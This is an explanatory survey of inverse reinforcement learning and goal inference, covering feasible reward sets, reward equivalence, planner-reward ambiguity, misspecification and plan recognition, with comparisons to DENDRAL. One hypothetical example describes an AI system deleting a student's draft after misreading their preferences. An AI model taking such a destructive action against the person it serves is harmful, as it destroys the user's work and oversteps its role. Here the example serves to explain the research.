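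A program of this kind can work on subjects where nobody knows how to write a complete generator. But if it stops without finding a particular idea, its user learns very little about that idea. The idea might be false or uninteresting, or the heuristics might never have led to it.

Lindsay and colleagues think this approach is worth trying when a complete generator is unavailable and one solution is enough. A mathematician looking for an interesting conjecture is in this position. If the program proposes a good one, the mathematician can try to prove it, and any proof will be valid even if the program missed other good conjectures.

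A chemist with an unknown compound is usually trying to identify the particular molecule in the sample. To do this by elimination, the chemist needs to know the alternatives.

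## Can every reward function that fits an agent's behavior be written down?

If a reward function is an acceptable stand-in for a goal, mathematicians can describe exactly all the goals that could explain the behavior of an agent in a small, fully known environment. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding the reward functions that could explain an agent's behavior. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a high reward.

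In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterized the set of all reward functions that fit an agent's behavior. They wanted the reward function as well as the policy because a reward function still applies when the surroundings change. For example, a Boston driver's priorities are still relevant in Chicago, where a list of the turns the driver made at every corner in Boston would be useless. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes their view that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

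### The model of the environment

The observer needs a model of the agent's environment. The model lists the states the agent can be in and the actions it can take, and gives the probability of each next state for every combination of state and action. It also includes a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if two steps later. Adding a reward function to this model gives a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning.

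The observer needs the transition probabilities to know what the agent passed up. If the elevator is broken, taking the stairs is no evidence that a person dislikes elevators.

The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives any state a higher value.

### Ng and Russell's condition

Suppose each state has a fixed reward, so that a reward function for n states is a column of n numbers, R. A policy π is optimal for R exactly when

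(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a

P_π is a table of transition probabilities under the agent's policy π, and its row for each state gives the chance of each next state. P_a is the same kind of table for an agent that always takes action a. I is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. The exponent −1 means a matrix inverse, the equivalent of division. The left side has one number for each state, and none of these may be negative.

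Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, starts the proof from Bellman's optimality principle. A policy is optimal if the agent can never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. The condition follows in four steps:

1. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the column of values V satisfies V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R.
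2. An agent that takes action a once and then returns to its policy can expect R + γP_aV.
3. The policy is optimal if R + γP_πV is at least as large as R + γP_aV in every state. R and γ appear on both sides, which leaves P_πV ≥ P_aV.
4. Replacing V with the expression from step 1 gives Ng and Russell's condition.

Anyone can test a proposed reward function by putting its numbers into these inequalities. With n states and k actions, there are at most n(k − 1) inequalities to check, because the agent's own action in each state passes automatically.

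If two reward functions meet the condition, so does their sum, and so does either one multiplied by a positive number. The solutions therefore form a cone, a region that extends outward from zero without limit. The cone always contains the reward function that is zero everywhere. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this solution degenerate because it makes every policy optimal. Any reward function that gives all states the same number also makes every policy optimal, so no behavior can rule these functions out.

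Researchers now call the set of solutions the feasible reward set. The inequalities describe it completely, since a reward function fits the behavior exactly when it satisfies all of them. But the set is infinite, so no program can list its members as DENDRAL listed the isomers of a formula. Ng and Russell suggested choosing one member by rules of thumb. They preferred reward functions that made the agent's action much better than the next best one, and among those they preferred small rewards.

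### An agent with two states

Suppose an environment has two states, 1 and 2, and an agent can either stay in its current state or move to the other. An observer sees that the agent moves whenever it is in state 1 and stays whenever it is in state 2. For which rewards R₁ and R₂ is this policy optimal?

In state 2 the agent collects R₂ forever, so V₂ = R₂ / (1 − γ). In state 1 it collects R₁ once and then goes to state 2, so V₁ = R₁ + γV₂. In both states the agent's own action leads to state 2 and the other action leads to state 1, so the condition is V₂ ≥ V₁ each time. Subtracting gives

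V₂ − V₁ = (1 − γ)V₂ − R₁ = R₂ − R₁

The policy is therefore optimal whenever R₂ ≥ R₁, for any discount factor. The pairs (3, 5), (0, 1), (−100, −99) and (7, 7) all fit.

These pairs represent only two different goals. Adding the same number to both rewards changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the observer can subtract R₁ from both and write each solution as (0, d), where d is zero or more. Multiplying both by a positive number only changes the units, so if d is above zero the observer can divide by it. This leaves (0, 0), for an agent that does not care which state it is in, and (0, 1), for an agent that prefers state 2.

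The complete list of goals for this environment has three entries. The observed behavior eliminated the third, (0, −1), which is the goal of an agent that prefers state 1.

This list is complete only for rewards that depend on the state alone. If the agent alternated between the two states forever, the condition would require both V₁ ≥ V₂ and V₂ ≥ V₁, which is possible only if R₁ = R₂. The only explanation on the list would then be indifference. An agent that liked moving for its own sake would also behave this way, but expressing that goal takes a reward that depends on the action. A chemist who used the first DENDRAL generator on a compound with a ring would have a similar problem, because the generator produced only structures without rings. Since indifference fits any behavior, the observer's list would never be empty, so an empty list could not warn the observer that a goal was missing.

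### When do two reward functions express the same goal?

DENDRAL's generator avoided duplicates by giving each molecule one canonical form. Duplicates among reward functions are a bigger problem when the reward can depend on the action and the next state as well as the current state, because functions that look quite different can then lead to the same choices.

Ng, Harada and Russell identified the main source of these duplicates in 1999 and called it potential shaping. It starts with an arbitrary number Φ(s) for each state s, called the state's potential. The reward R(s, a, s′) for going from state s to state s′ by action a then becomes

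R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the discounted potential of each state it enters and loses the potential of each state it leaves. Over a long path, these terms cancel, because whatever the agent gains on entering a state it loses on the next step. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent doesn't control where it starts.

In the two-state environment with γ = 0.9, let the original reward be 1 for each step that begins in state 2. Shaping with Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 10 gives the middle column of this table:

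| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Move from 1 to 2 | 0 | 9 | 0.45 |
| Stay in 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Move from 2 to 1 | 1 | −9 | −0.45 |

The two rewards rank policies the same way, although they look like different goals: the original like being in state 2, and the shaped one like arriving there, with a penalty for leaving. An agent that starts in state 1, moves to state 2 and stays there earns a discounted total of 9 under either reward. If it starts in state 2, the shaped total is 10 lower for every policy, so the ranking doesn't change.

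*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) treats two reward functions as equivalent if shaping and multiplying by a positive number can turn one into the other. Adding a constant is a special case of shaping. Equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. No broader rule of this kind is possible, because any other addition to the reward produces completely different optimal policies for some reward function in some environment.

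Their method, EPIC, computes a canonical form C(R) that is the same for all shaped versions of a reward function:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E is an average over random states S and S′ and random actions A. The formula adds the discounted average reward for steps from the state the agent enters, subtracts the average reward for steps from the state it leaves, and subtracts a constant. The last column of the table shows the results when all states and actions are equally likely. For the move from 1 to 2, the original reward gives 0 + 0.9 − 0 − 0.45 = 0.45, and the shaped reward gives 9 − 4.05 − 4.5 − 0 = 0.45.

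EPIC then compares the canonical forms by their correlation, which ignores scale. The resulting distance ranges from 0 for equivalent reward functions to 1 for opposite ones. It is a pseudometric, meaning that the distance between two different functions can be zero. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) recommends pseudometrics for comparing rewards because they can identify equivalent rewards with different numerical values.

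*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also removes duplicates that involve chance. If an action has two equally likely results, a reward of 10 for either result has the same average as 20 for one and nothing for the other. Within a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and this kind of redistribution.

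To get a canonical form, the method starts with any reference policy and replaces each reward with the average gain or loss from taking that action once instead of following the reference policy. With "always stay" as the reference policy, both rewards in the table become the shaped one. The method then divides the result by its size, unless the result is zero, as it is for an indifferent agent.

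EPIC needs no transition probabilities, so researchers can use it when they don't know where an agent will operate. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimizing one reward function when the other is correct, if the comparison covers the steps the agent will take. Skalse and colleagues object that this guarantee covers only optimal policies and measures the loss in a way that misses what matters in practice. The STARC guarantee covers all policies, but only in the environment whose transition probabilities were used to calculate the distance.

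### Counting the goals in one environment

Even without duplicates, there are usually infinitely many reward functions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes rewards by which actions they make optimal in each state. If rewards that make the same actions optimal in every state count as the same, the number of classes is finite. With k actions, a state has 2^k − 1 possible sets of optimal actions, since at least one action must be optimal. An environment with n states therefore has at most (2^k − 1)^n classes.

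If rewards can depend on actions, every one of these classes contains at least one reward function. A program can give a reward of 0 to each action in the chosen sets and −1 to every other action. The highest possible total is then 0, which an agent gets only by always choosing from those sets. The program could step through the combinations of sets in order and produce exactly one reward function for each class.

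The two-state environment has 3 × 3 = 9 such classes, including one for agents that like to move. An environment with ten states and four actions in each has 15^10, or about 577 billion. If an observer knows which single action the agent takes in each of the ten states, 8^10 classes still fit, or about 1.07 billion, because any of the other three actions in a state might be equally good. If the observer also knows that the agent sometimes takes every optimal action, only one class remains.

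This list has the formal properties of DENDRAL's, but it is much less useful. Each class only specifies which actions are best in one environment, so it can't be used to predict behavior in another. In a list of classes for the CoinRun training levels, for example, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end would have been one goal.

### Goals that differ only in another environment

In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but an agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

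A list that covered all environments would have to separate these goals, and it could not be finite. Suppose A is worth 1, C is worth 0 and B is worth some number b in between. If the agent can choose either B for certain or a gamble that leads to A with probability p and otherwise to C, it should gamble if p is greater than b. For any two values of b, there is a gamble on which agents with those values would choose differently, so every value between 0 and 1 is a different goal.

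Rewards for steps that never happen cause more trouble. The reward function in the two-state environment could give 1 for each step that begins in state 2, and 1,000 if the agent tries to stay in state 1 but ends up in state 2. Staying always works in that environment, so the extra reward has no effect and no observation there could reveal it. But if the agent moves to an environment where staying fails 10% of the time, its best policy with γ = 0.9 is to keep trying to stay in state 1 until it ends up in state 2, then move back and try again. This reverses its previous behavior in both states.

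Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this in their 2022 paper. Where two environments have different transition probabilities, a reward function equivalent to the true one in the first environment can give actions any average reward in the second. The proof requires rewards that can vary with the next state. An observer can avoid this problem by allowing only rewards that depend on the current state and action, but the example with A, B and C would remain.

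### What different kinds of data can determine

The same paper works out what an observer could learn from unlimited data of various kinds in a single environment. Some of the data come from watching an agent, and others come from asking a person which of two histories of behavior is better. These are four of the results:

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| A policy that takes every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
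| The policy of a noisy agent | Shaping, and redistribution among chance results |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards for impossible steps |

The noisy agent sometimes takes worse actions, but it takes better ones more often, according to a known formula. Its mistakes are informative because it makes fewer of them when more is at stake. They can also rule out indifference, since an indifferent agent of this type would choose all actions equally often. Mistakes are also informative when a person compares two fragments. If the person never erred, the comparisons would reveal only which fragment was better, but errors that are more common in close cases also reveal by how much. These inferences require the observer to know the right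 formula for the mistakes, and Skalse and colleagues point out that human behavior rarely matches the standard formulas.

Different types of data from the same environment tend to leave similar ambiguities, so observing the agent in several environments often helps more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that this can resolve the ambiguity for agents that give up some reward for randomness in their choices. Observing the same agent with two different discount factors can also be enough.

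The two-state example shows why a second discount factor helps. With γ = 0.9, waiting one step in state 1 before moving lowers the agent's return by 0.9 under both the original and the shaped reward, so a noisy agent would make this mistake equally often with either. With γ = 0.5, waiting lowers the return by 0.5 under the original reward and 4.5 under the shaped one, so an agent with the shaped reward would make the mistake much less often.

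### Estimating the set from records

So far, the observer has known the agent's policy and the transition probabilities exactly. In practice, observers must estimate both from a limited number of observations, and for a long time most methods then selected a single reward function. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues proposed estimating the whole feasible reward set and leaving the choice of one function for later. Researchers could then calculate how many observations would bring the estimated set close to the true one.

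The number of observations needed is manageable for small environments if the observer can try any action in any state and ask what the agent would do there. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, cite a 2023 algorithm whose required observations grow at most with the square of the number of states. The number also depends on how clearly the agent's action beats the alternatives. Komanduru and Honorio proved that, with n states and k actions, their method for finding one suitable reward function needs on the order of n² log(nk) / β² observations, where β measures that margin. The number grows without limit as β approaches zero.

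Usually the observer has only a fixed set of records and cannot run experiments. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli studied this case in *Offline Inverse RL* (2024). The 2021 definition required the agent's policy to be optimal in every state, but records contain no evidence about states the agent never visits. Lazzati and colleagues therefore required only that the policy earn the highest possible total reward from the agent's starting point.

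The records may also leave out what some actions would have led to. Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate two sets. The smaller one contains the reward functions that fit the behavior in every environment consistent with the records, and the larger one contains those that fit in at least one such environment. The true feasible set lies between them. Their algorithm, PIRLO, can sort proposed reward functions into those that fit, those that don't, and those that cannot be settled from the records, while keeping the probability of error below a chosen limit.

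Lazzati and colleagues prove that if the records show only the agent's own behavior, every reward function in the smaller set gives the agent's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative, in every state the agent visits. The set therefore leaves out any reward function under which the agent gives up immediate reward for later reward. Suppose the two-state agent slightly dislikes the effort of moving but moves to state 2 anyway because it likes being there. An observer who has never seen the agent stay in state 1 cannot be sure of this explanation, because staying might also have led to state 2, without the effort.

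The explanations that are certain to fit therefore come close to "the agent does this because it likes doing it". They exclude any goal for which the agent accepts less reward now to get more later, which is much of what people mean by pursuing a goal. Data on the alternatives can solve this problem. If the observer knows that another action leads somewhere different, some reward functions that give that action a higher immediate reward can also be certain to fit.

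Large environments are a more basic obstacle. Lazzati and colleagues (2025) prove that when the number of states is very large or infinite, no method can estimate the feasible set efficiently without further assumptions. This is true even if rewards and transition probabilities are simple combinations of known features. The paper mentions driving a car and flying a helicopter as tasks with too many states.

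They propose replacing the yes-or-no question with a score called reward compatibility, which is the highest total any policy could earn under a reward function minus the total the observed policy earns. A difference of zero means that the reward function is in the feasible set. If the two-state agent starts in state 1 with γ = 0.9, and the rewards are 1 for state 1 and 0.9 for state 2, it earns 9.1 out of a possible 10. If the rewards are 1 and 0, it earns only 1 out of 10. Neither reward function is in the feasible set, but the first explains the agent's behavior much better.

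For environments built from known features, the number of observations needed to estimate these scores depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. But the method can only test reward functions that someone proposes, because it has no equivalent of DENDRAL's generator.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep the feasible set but no longer require an agent that acts optimally. They use several imperfect agents that share a goal, each with a stated limit on how far its behavior falls short of the best possible. Each agent rules out the reward functions under which its behavior would fall short by more than its limit, and the candidates are the reward functions that no agent rules out. Adding an agent never enlarges this set, and is certain to shrink it if the new agent spends enough time on actions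 that no earlier agent took and has a low enough limit.

Kim and colleagues also prove that the surviving rewards can come close to those that fit a perfect agent that nobody has observed. This happens if a mixture of the observed agents behaves almost perfectly. It can also happen when none of them is close to perfect, if their behavior varies enough to expose each wrong reward function. In either case the stated limits must be correct, because a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward function, just as a wrong entry on BADLIST could exclude the true molecule. A reward function that gives every action the same number survives however many agents the observer adds, so Kim and colleagues need extra rules to avoid choosing it.

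These methods also assume that agents try to maximize their expected total reward. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) describes a ship's captain who values port A at 10 and port B at 5, but the route to A passes through dangerous water. The captain, who is tired and likely to make steering errors, heads for B. A captain who maximized expected reward without allowing for such errors would have gone to A, so the feasible set excludes the captain's true reward function.

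## What must be assumed about how an agent pursues its goal?

The voyage led the observer to rule out the ship captain's true reward function only because the observer's theory of how goals lead to behavior did not allow for steering errors.

DENDRAL could test a structure against a spectrum because its PREDICTOR computed spectra from structures. Testing a goal hypothesis likewise requires a forward model that predicts behavior from a goal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens if the observer has to infer this model along with the goal.

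### One choice with 24 explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a reward function paired with a planner. The planner is a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. It includes everything that affects how well the agent pursues its goals, such as biases, false beliefs and limited foresight.

Suppose a vending machine offers coffee and tea, and a person chooses coffee. Without duplicates, there are three possible goals: the person prefers coffee, prefers tea, or does not care. A planner assigns a drink to each of these goals, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners and 3 × 8 = 24 pairs. The choice of coffee eliminates half of them. These are three of the 12 that remain:

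| Planner | Goal |
|---|---|
| Choose the drink with the higher reward | Prefers coffee |
| Choose the drink with the lower reward | Prefers tea |
| Always choose coffee | Does not care |

Each goal appears in four of the 12 remaining pairs, so the observer has correctly eliminated half of a complete list without learning anything about the person's goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in general that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. They need only a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. They assume that the observer already knows what the agent does in every state, so watching for longer would not help. Watching the agent in other environments can narrow down the reward function if the observer knows the planner, but not if the planner can be anything.

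An assistant who has to use the inferred goal to choose a drink for this person can do no better than toss a coin, which limits the expected loss to half of the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes the loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

The choice between pairs of planner and goal matters less for prediction if the observer already knows the agent's whole policy. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that discusses the paper, compares this case to two physical theories that always give identical predictions. No data could distinguish the theories, and a physicist could use either. But an observer who has seen only part of an agent's behavior has to predict the rest, and pairs that both fit the observed behavior can give different predictions. A goal hypothesis therefore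 needs a planner before it can be used to predict anything.

### Does simplicity select the right pair?

Most of the 12 pairs look contrived, and scientists usually prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. They argue in four steps that choosing the simplest pair would not work:

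1. Applying a planner to a reward function gives the policy, and this takes very little code. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Some contrived pairs are barely more complex than the policy. One combines a fixed habit with a reward of zero. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
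3. Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code. For every pair with reward R, there is a pair with reward −R that is about equally simple and gives the same behavior.
4. A pair that people would consider reasonable is probably more complex than the contrived ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias.

The last step is a conjecture. As evidence for it, Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include such details. They also point out that people disagree about which choices are rational and sometimes change their minds.

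The main conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false. The first two steps show that a reasonable pair could at best be as simple as the contrived ones, and the third shows that simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite.

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair has a one-character description, so Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claim to languages that can express the basic steps briefly. They also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the contrived pairs above but still allow mixtures, such as a fixed habit in some states and a made-up reward in the others.

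Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Observation alone cannot supply these. They infer that people already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants.

### Assuming that the agent usually chooses well

One such assumption is that the agent makes random mistakes but makes costly ones less often. The usual formula is the Boltzmann rule:

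P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

P(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes that action and acts optimally afterward. The sum covers all available actions. The number β sets how reliably the agent chooses well. The agent chooses at random when β is zero and almost always takes the best action when β is large.

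Suppose the person at the vending machine chooses coffee 73% of the time. Coffee is worth 1 more than tea if β is 1, 0.5 more if β is 2, and 1 less if β is −1. The percentage fits all three, and the observer can exclude the last only by assuming that β is positive.

A wrong positive value of β does little harm, because it only changes the units of the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to an agent that is slightly mistaken about its task. If one reward function close to the true one explains the agent's behavior in every environment, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the agent's own behavior does. The method cannot handle agents that never vary their choices, because someone who always chooses coffee, for example, does not show how much they prefer it.

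Kim and colleagues avoid the Boltzmann rule by assuming a limit on how much reward the agent gives up. If the coffee drinker gives up at most 0.2, tea can be worth at most 0.2 more than coffee. They construct cases where their method comes arbitrarily close to the right set of rewards, while a standard method based on noisy choice stays wrong by a fixed amount. But the limit is still a normative assumption, because it excludes agents that pursue their goals very badly.

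Random noise is a poor description of many human mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, as people often do. An observer who instead assumed that the student overvalues immediate rewards might infer that the student loves writing late at night. An AI system acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

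### How accurate does the model have to be?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which wrong assumptions about an agent's behavior still let an observer infer a usable reward function. An observer who assumes perfectly optimal behavior has no guarantee of this if the agent behaves in any other way. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule will still infer a reward function with the right optimal policies if the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often, whatever the exact probabilities. But if the observer needs the right ranking of all policies, including bad ones, the assumption can be wrong only about the value of β.

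They also found that the observer must know the agent's discount factor and the transition probabilities exactly to guarantee the right optimal policies. In 2022 they expected a small error in these numbers to have only a small effect, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that the effect can be large however small the error is.

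Their explanation uses an environment with three states. An agent starts in state 0 and can go to state 2 directly or through state 1. Suppose the reward is 1 for the direct step, −36 for the step from 0 to 1, and 40 for the step from 1 to 2. If the agent's discount factor is 0.95, the detour's total discounted reward is −36 + 0.95 × 40 = 2, which is more than the direct step gives, so the agent takes the detour. An observer who thinks the discount factor is 0.9 calculates −36 + 0.9 × 40 = 0, which is less than the direct step gives, and wrongly eliminates the true reward function.

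A better estimate of the discount factor does not remove the problem, because a smaller error can have the same effect when the rewards are larger. If the true value is 0.901, a cost of 1,800 and a payment of 2,000 also make the detour worth 2. Skalse and Abate prove that with any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the inferred reward function can be about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward function.

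Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging. With β = 1, a person who values coffee at 10.01 and tea at 10 chooses coffee 50.25% of the time. If the values are swapped, the person chooses coffee 49.75% of the time. An observer who misjudges the percentage by half a point may infer the opposite preference.

These are worst cases, and one bad reward function is enough to break the guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding such functions beforehand might help, but the observer would have to be sure that the true reward function was not among them.

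Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that a tiny bias in the behavior model can cause a huge error in the inferred reward, but their proof places the bias at exactly the actions in the observer's records, which they consider unlikely in practice. They then prove that the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the behavior model if, roughly, making an option more rewarding never makes someone who already prefers it switch to another. In their experiments with small grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward. The tests included a bias derived from real players.

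Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which rules out the kind of ambiguity in the three-state example. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems do not meet this condition. The optimistic result therefore supports work on better behavior models only where other information has already removed most of the ambiguity.

More accurate models of human behavior are possible. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe methods that account for people's attitudes to risk and their tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. They do not expect any such model to become completely accurate, except perhaps in very narrow settings.

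A known bias can even make an agent's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a situation in which a rational agent stays away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so its behavior does not reveal which one it prefers. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can infer the preference.

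### Learning the planner from known goals

If an observer knows what an agent wants in some tasks, they can study how it pursues those goals and apply the results to other tasks. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated agents moving around a grid. Some agents gave in to small rewards nearby, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and others could plan only a few steps ahead.

The researchers trained a neural network to predict an agent's policy from a task and its known rewards. For tasks with unknown rewards, they kept the network fixed and adjusted the rewards until its predictions matched what the agent did. This relies on the agent planning the same way in both sets of tasks. They also tried a version without known rewards, in which they kept the network close to optimal planning.

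Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was a less accurate planner than an exact calculation, and the lost accuracy usually outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. That disadvantage came from the networks available in 2019 and may not be permanent. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes a more direct approach, using supervised learning to infer rewards from behavior that may be arbitrarily far from optimal.

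The agent's beliefs matter too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how far behavior can reveal an agent's world model, which covers both its rewards and how it thinks its environment works. It considers which actions an agent might take under any world model that fits its behavior, rather than choosing one.

### Looking inside the agent

An observer might also examine how the agent makes its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob has been betting confidently, but only one unlikely pair of cards would let him win. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands.

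Alice may want to win the money and think, based on the cards, that her chances are good enough to call. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect him to win because he seems confident. The two goals are opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

If Alice were a computer program, we might be able to answer the question by reading her code. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Another estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below 50%.

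This works only if the observer correctly identifies what each quantity in the program represents. If the number in the second program were Bob's chance of winning instead of Alice's, the same code would describe a player who wants the money. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the problem of symbol grounding. To study a real person this way, an observer would have to work out what the "symbols" in a human brain are and what they mean. Internal evidence can separate explanations that behavior cannot, but the observer needs an independent way to check what the internal quantities mean.

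### How chemists checked their forward model

Chemists would have had the same difficulty if they had been free to invent a different theory of fragmentation for each structure, because any of the 698 candidates for C8H16O could then have explained the spectrum of 4-octanone. DENDRAL instead applied the same rules to every candidate, and chemists could test those rules on compounds whose structures they already knew from synthesis or other measurements.

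This is how the project found mistakes such as the peak the PREDICTOR missed for 3-octanone. If the researchers had not known what was in the sample, they might have accepted the structure the program ranked first.

Agents whose goals are known independently are harder to find than the chemists' reference compounds. A person can state a goal, but the statement is also behavior, and an observer needs assumptions about the person's honesty and self-knowledge to interpret it. Researchers can train AI models to have a hidden objective that the researchers know, which comes closer to a reference compound.

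Even then, a forward model that works for one group may fail for another. Chemists could find the limits of DENDRAL's zero-order theory by measuring known compounds from other families. Someone studying agents would need a similarly wide range of systems whose goals are already known.

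## Where has a complete search over candidate goals been carried out?

Researchers have run complete searches over goals in settings where they chose the candidates, or the language for describing them, in advance. They also fixed a forward model, usually by assuming that the agent pursues its goal in the most efficient or most rewarding way. A program can then test every candidate against the agent's behavior, as DENDRAL tested every structure that met its constraints.

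### Goals on a fixed list

Plan recognition is the problem of working out an agent's goal from some of its actions. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) defines it exactly. The observer has a finite list of possible goals and a description of the environment, including what each action requires, changes and costs. A plan is optimal for a goal if no other plan reaches that goal at a lower cost. The solution is the set of all goals on the list that have at least one optimal plan containing the observed actions in the order they were observed. The observer may have missed some actions, so the plan can include others in between.

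In one example, an agent starts in room A of a building and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees it go from A to B and later from F to G. Shortest routes to I and K can include both moves, but no shortest route to C does, so only I and K remain as possible goals.

A goal can have a huge number of optimal plans, so checking them one at a time would be slow. Ramírez and Geffner instead turn each observed action into an extra goal, represented by a marker. The agent can collect all the markers only by performing the observed actions in order. For each candidate goal, a planning program calculates the lowest cost of reaching it, both with and without the requirement to collect every marker. The goal explains the observations exactly when the two costs are equal.

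In another example, an agent is rearranging a stack of six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray" from top to bottom. The observer sees the agent take T off A, take R off E, and later pick T up from the table. Picking T up again would be wasted effort if the word were "year", which has no T, or "yeast", which has T at the bottom. That leaves "tray", where T goes on top, so the agent has to set it aside and pick it up again at the end.

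Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on 2,447 problems of four kinds. For each problem, they picked a goal from the list, found an optimal plan for it, and gave the program some or all of the plan's actions. These are the average numbers of goals:

| Question | On the list | Left after 10% of actions | Left after 50% | Left after 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which word is the agent spelling? | 20.3 | 10.3 | 2.08 | 1.24 |
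| Where is the agent going? | 11.3 | 2.03 | 1.14 | 1.03 |
| Where is it going, if it needs keys? | 6.5 | 2.01 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Where are the packages going? | 10.0 | 2.45 | 1.07 | 1.00 |

The exact method took 20 to 24 minutes for an average spelling problem. A rough approximation took less than half a second but sometimes dropped goals that it should have kept. When 10% of the actions had been observed, these wrongly dropped goals made up about 17% of all the goals that either method accepted. For an observer who reasons by elimination, wrongly dropping a goal is worse than wrongly keeping one, because the dropped goal could be the true one.

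The exact method could not make this mistake in the tests, because the true goal was always on the list and the agent always followed an optimal plan. Real agents don't always meet these conditions. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) describes an agent that crosses a grid to one of six possible goals by a path that is not the shortest way to any of them. The 2009 method rejects all six. This empty result shows the observer that an assumption is wrong, which a feasible reward set cannot do because it is never empty. But the result doesn't show whether the goal was missing from the list or the agent planned badly.

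The 2010 method ranks the goals instead of rejecting them. For each goal G, it compares the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O with that of the cheapest plan that does not:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β[c(G, O) − c(G, not O)]))

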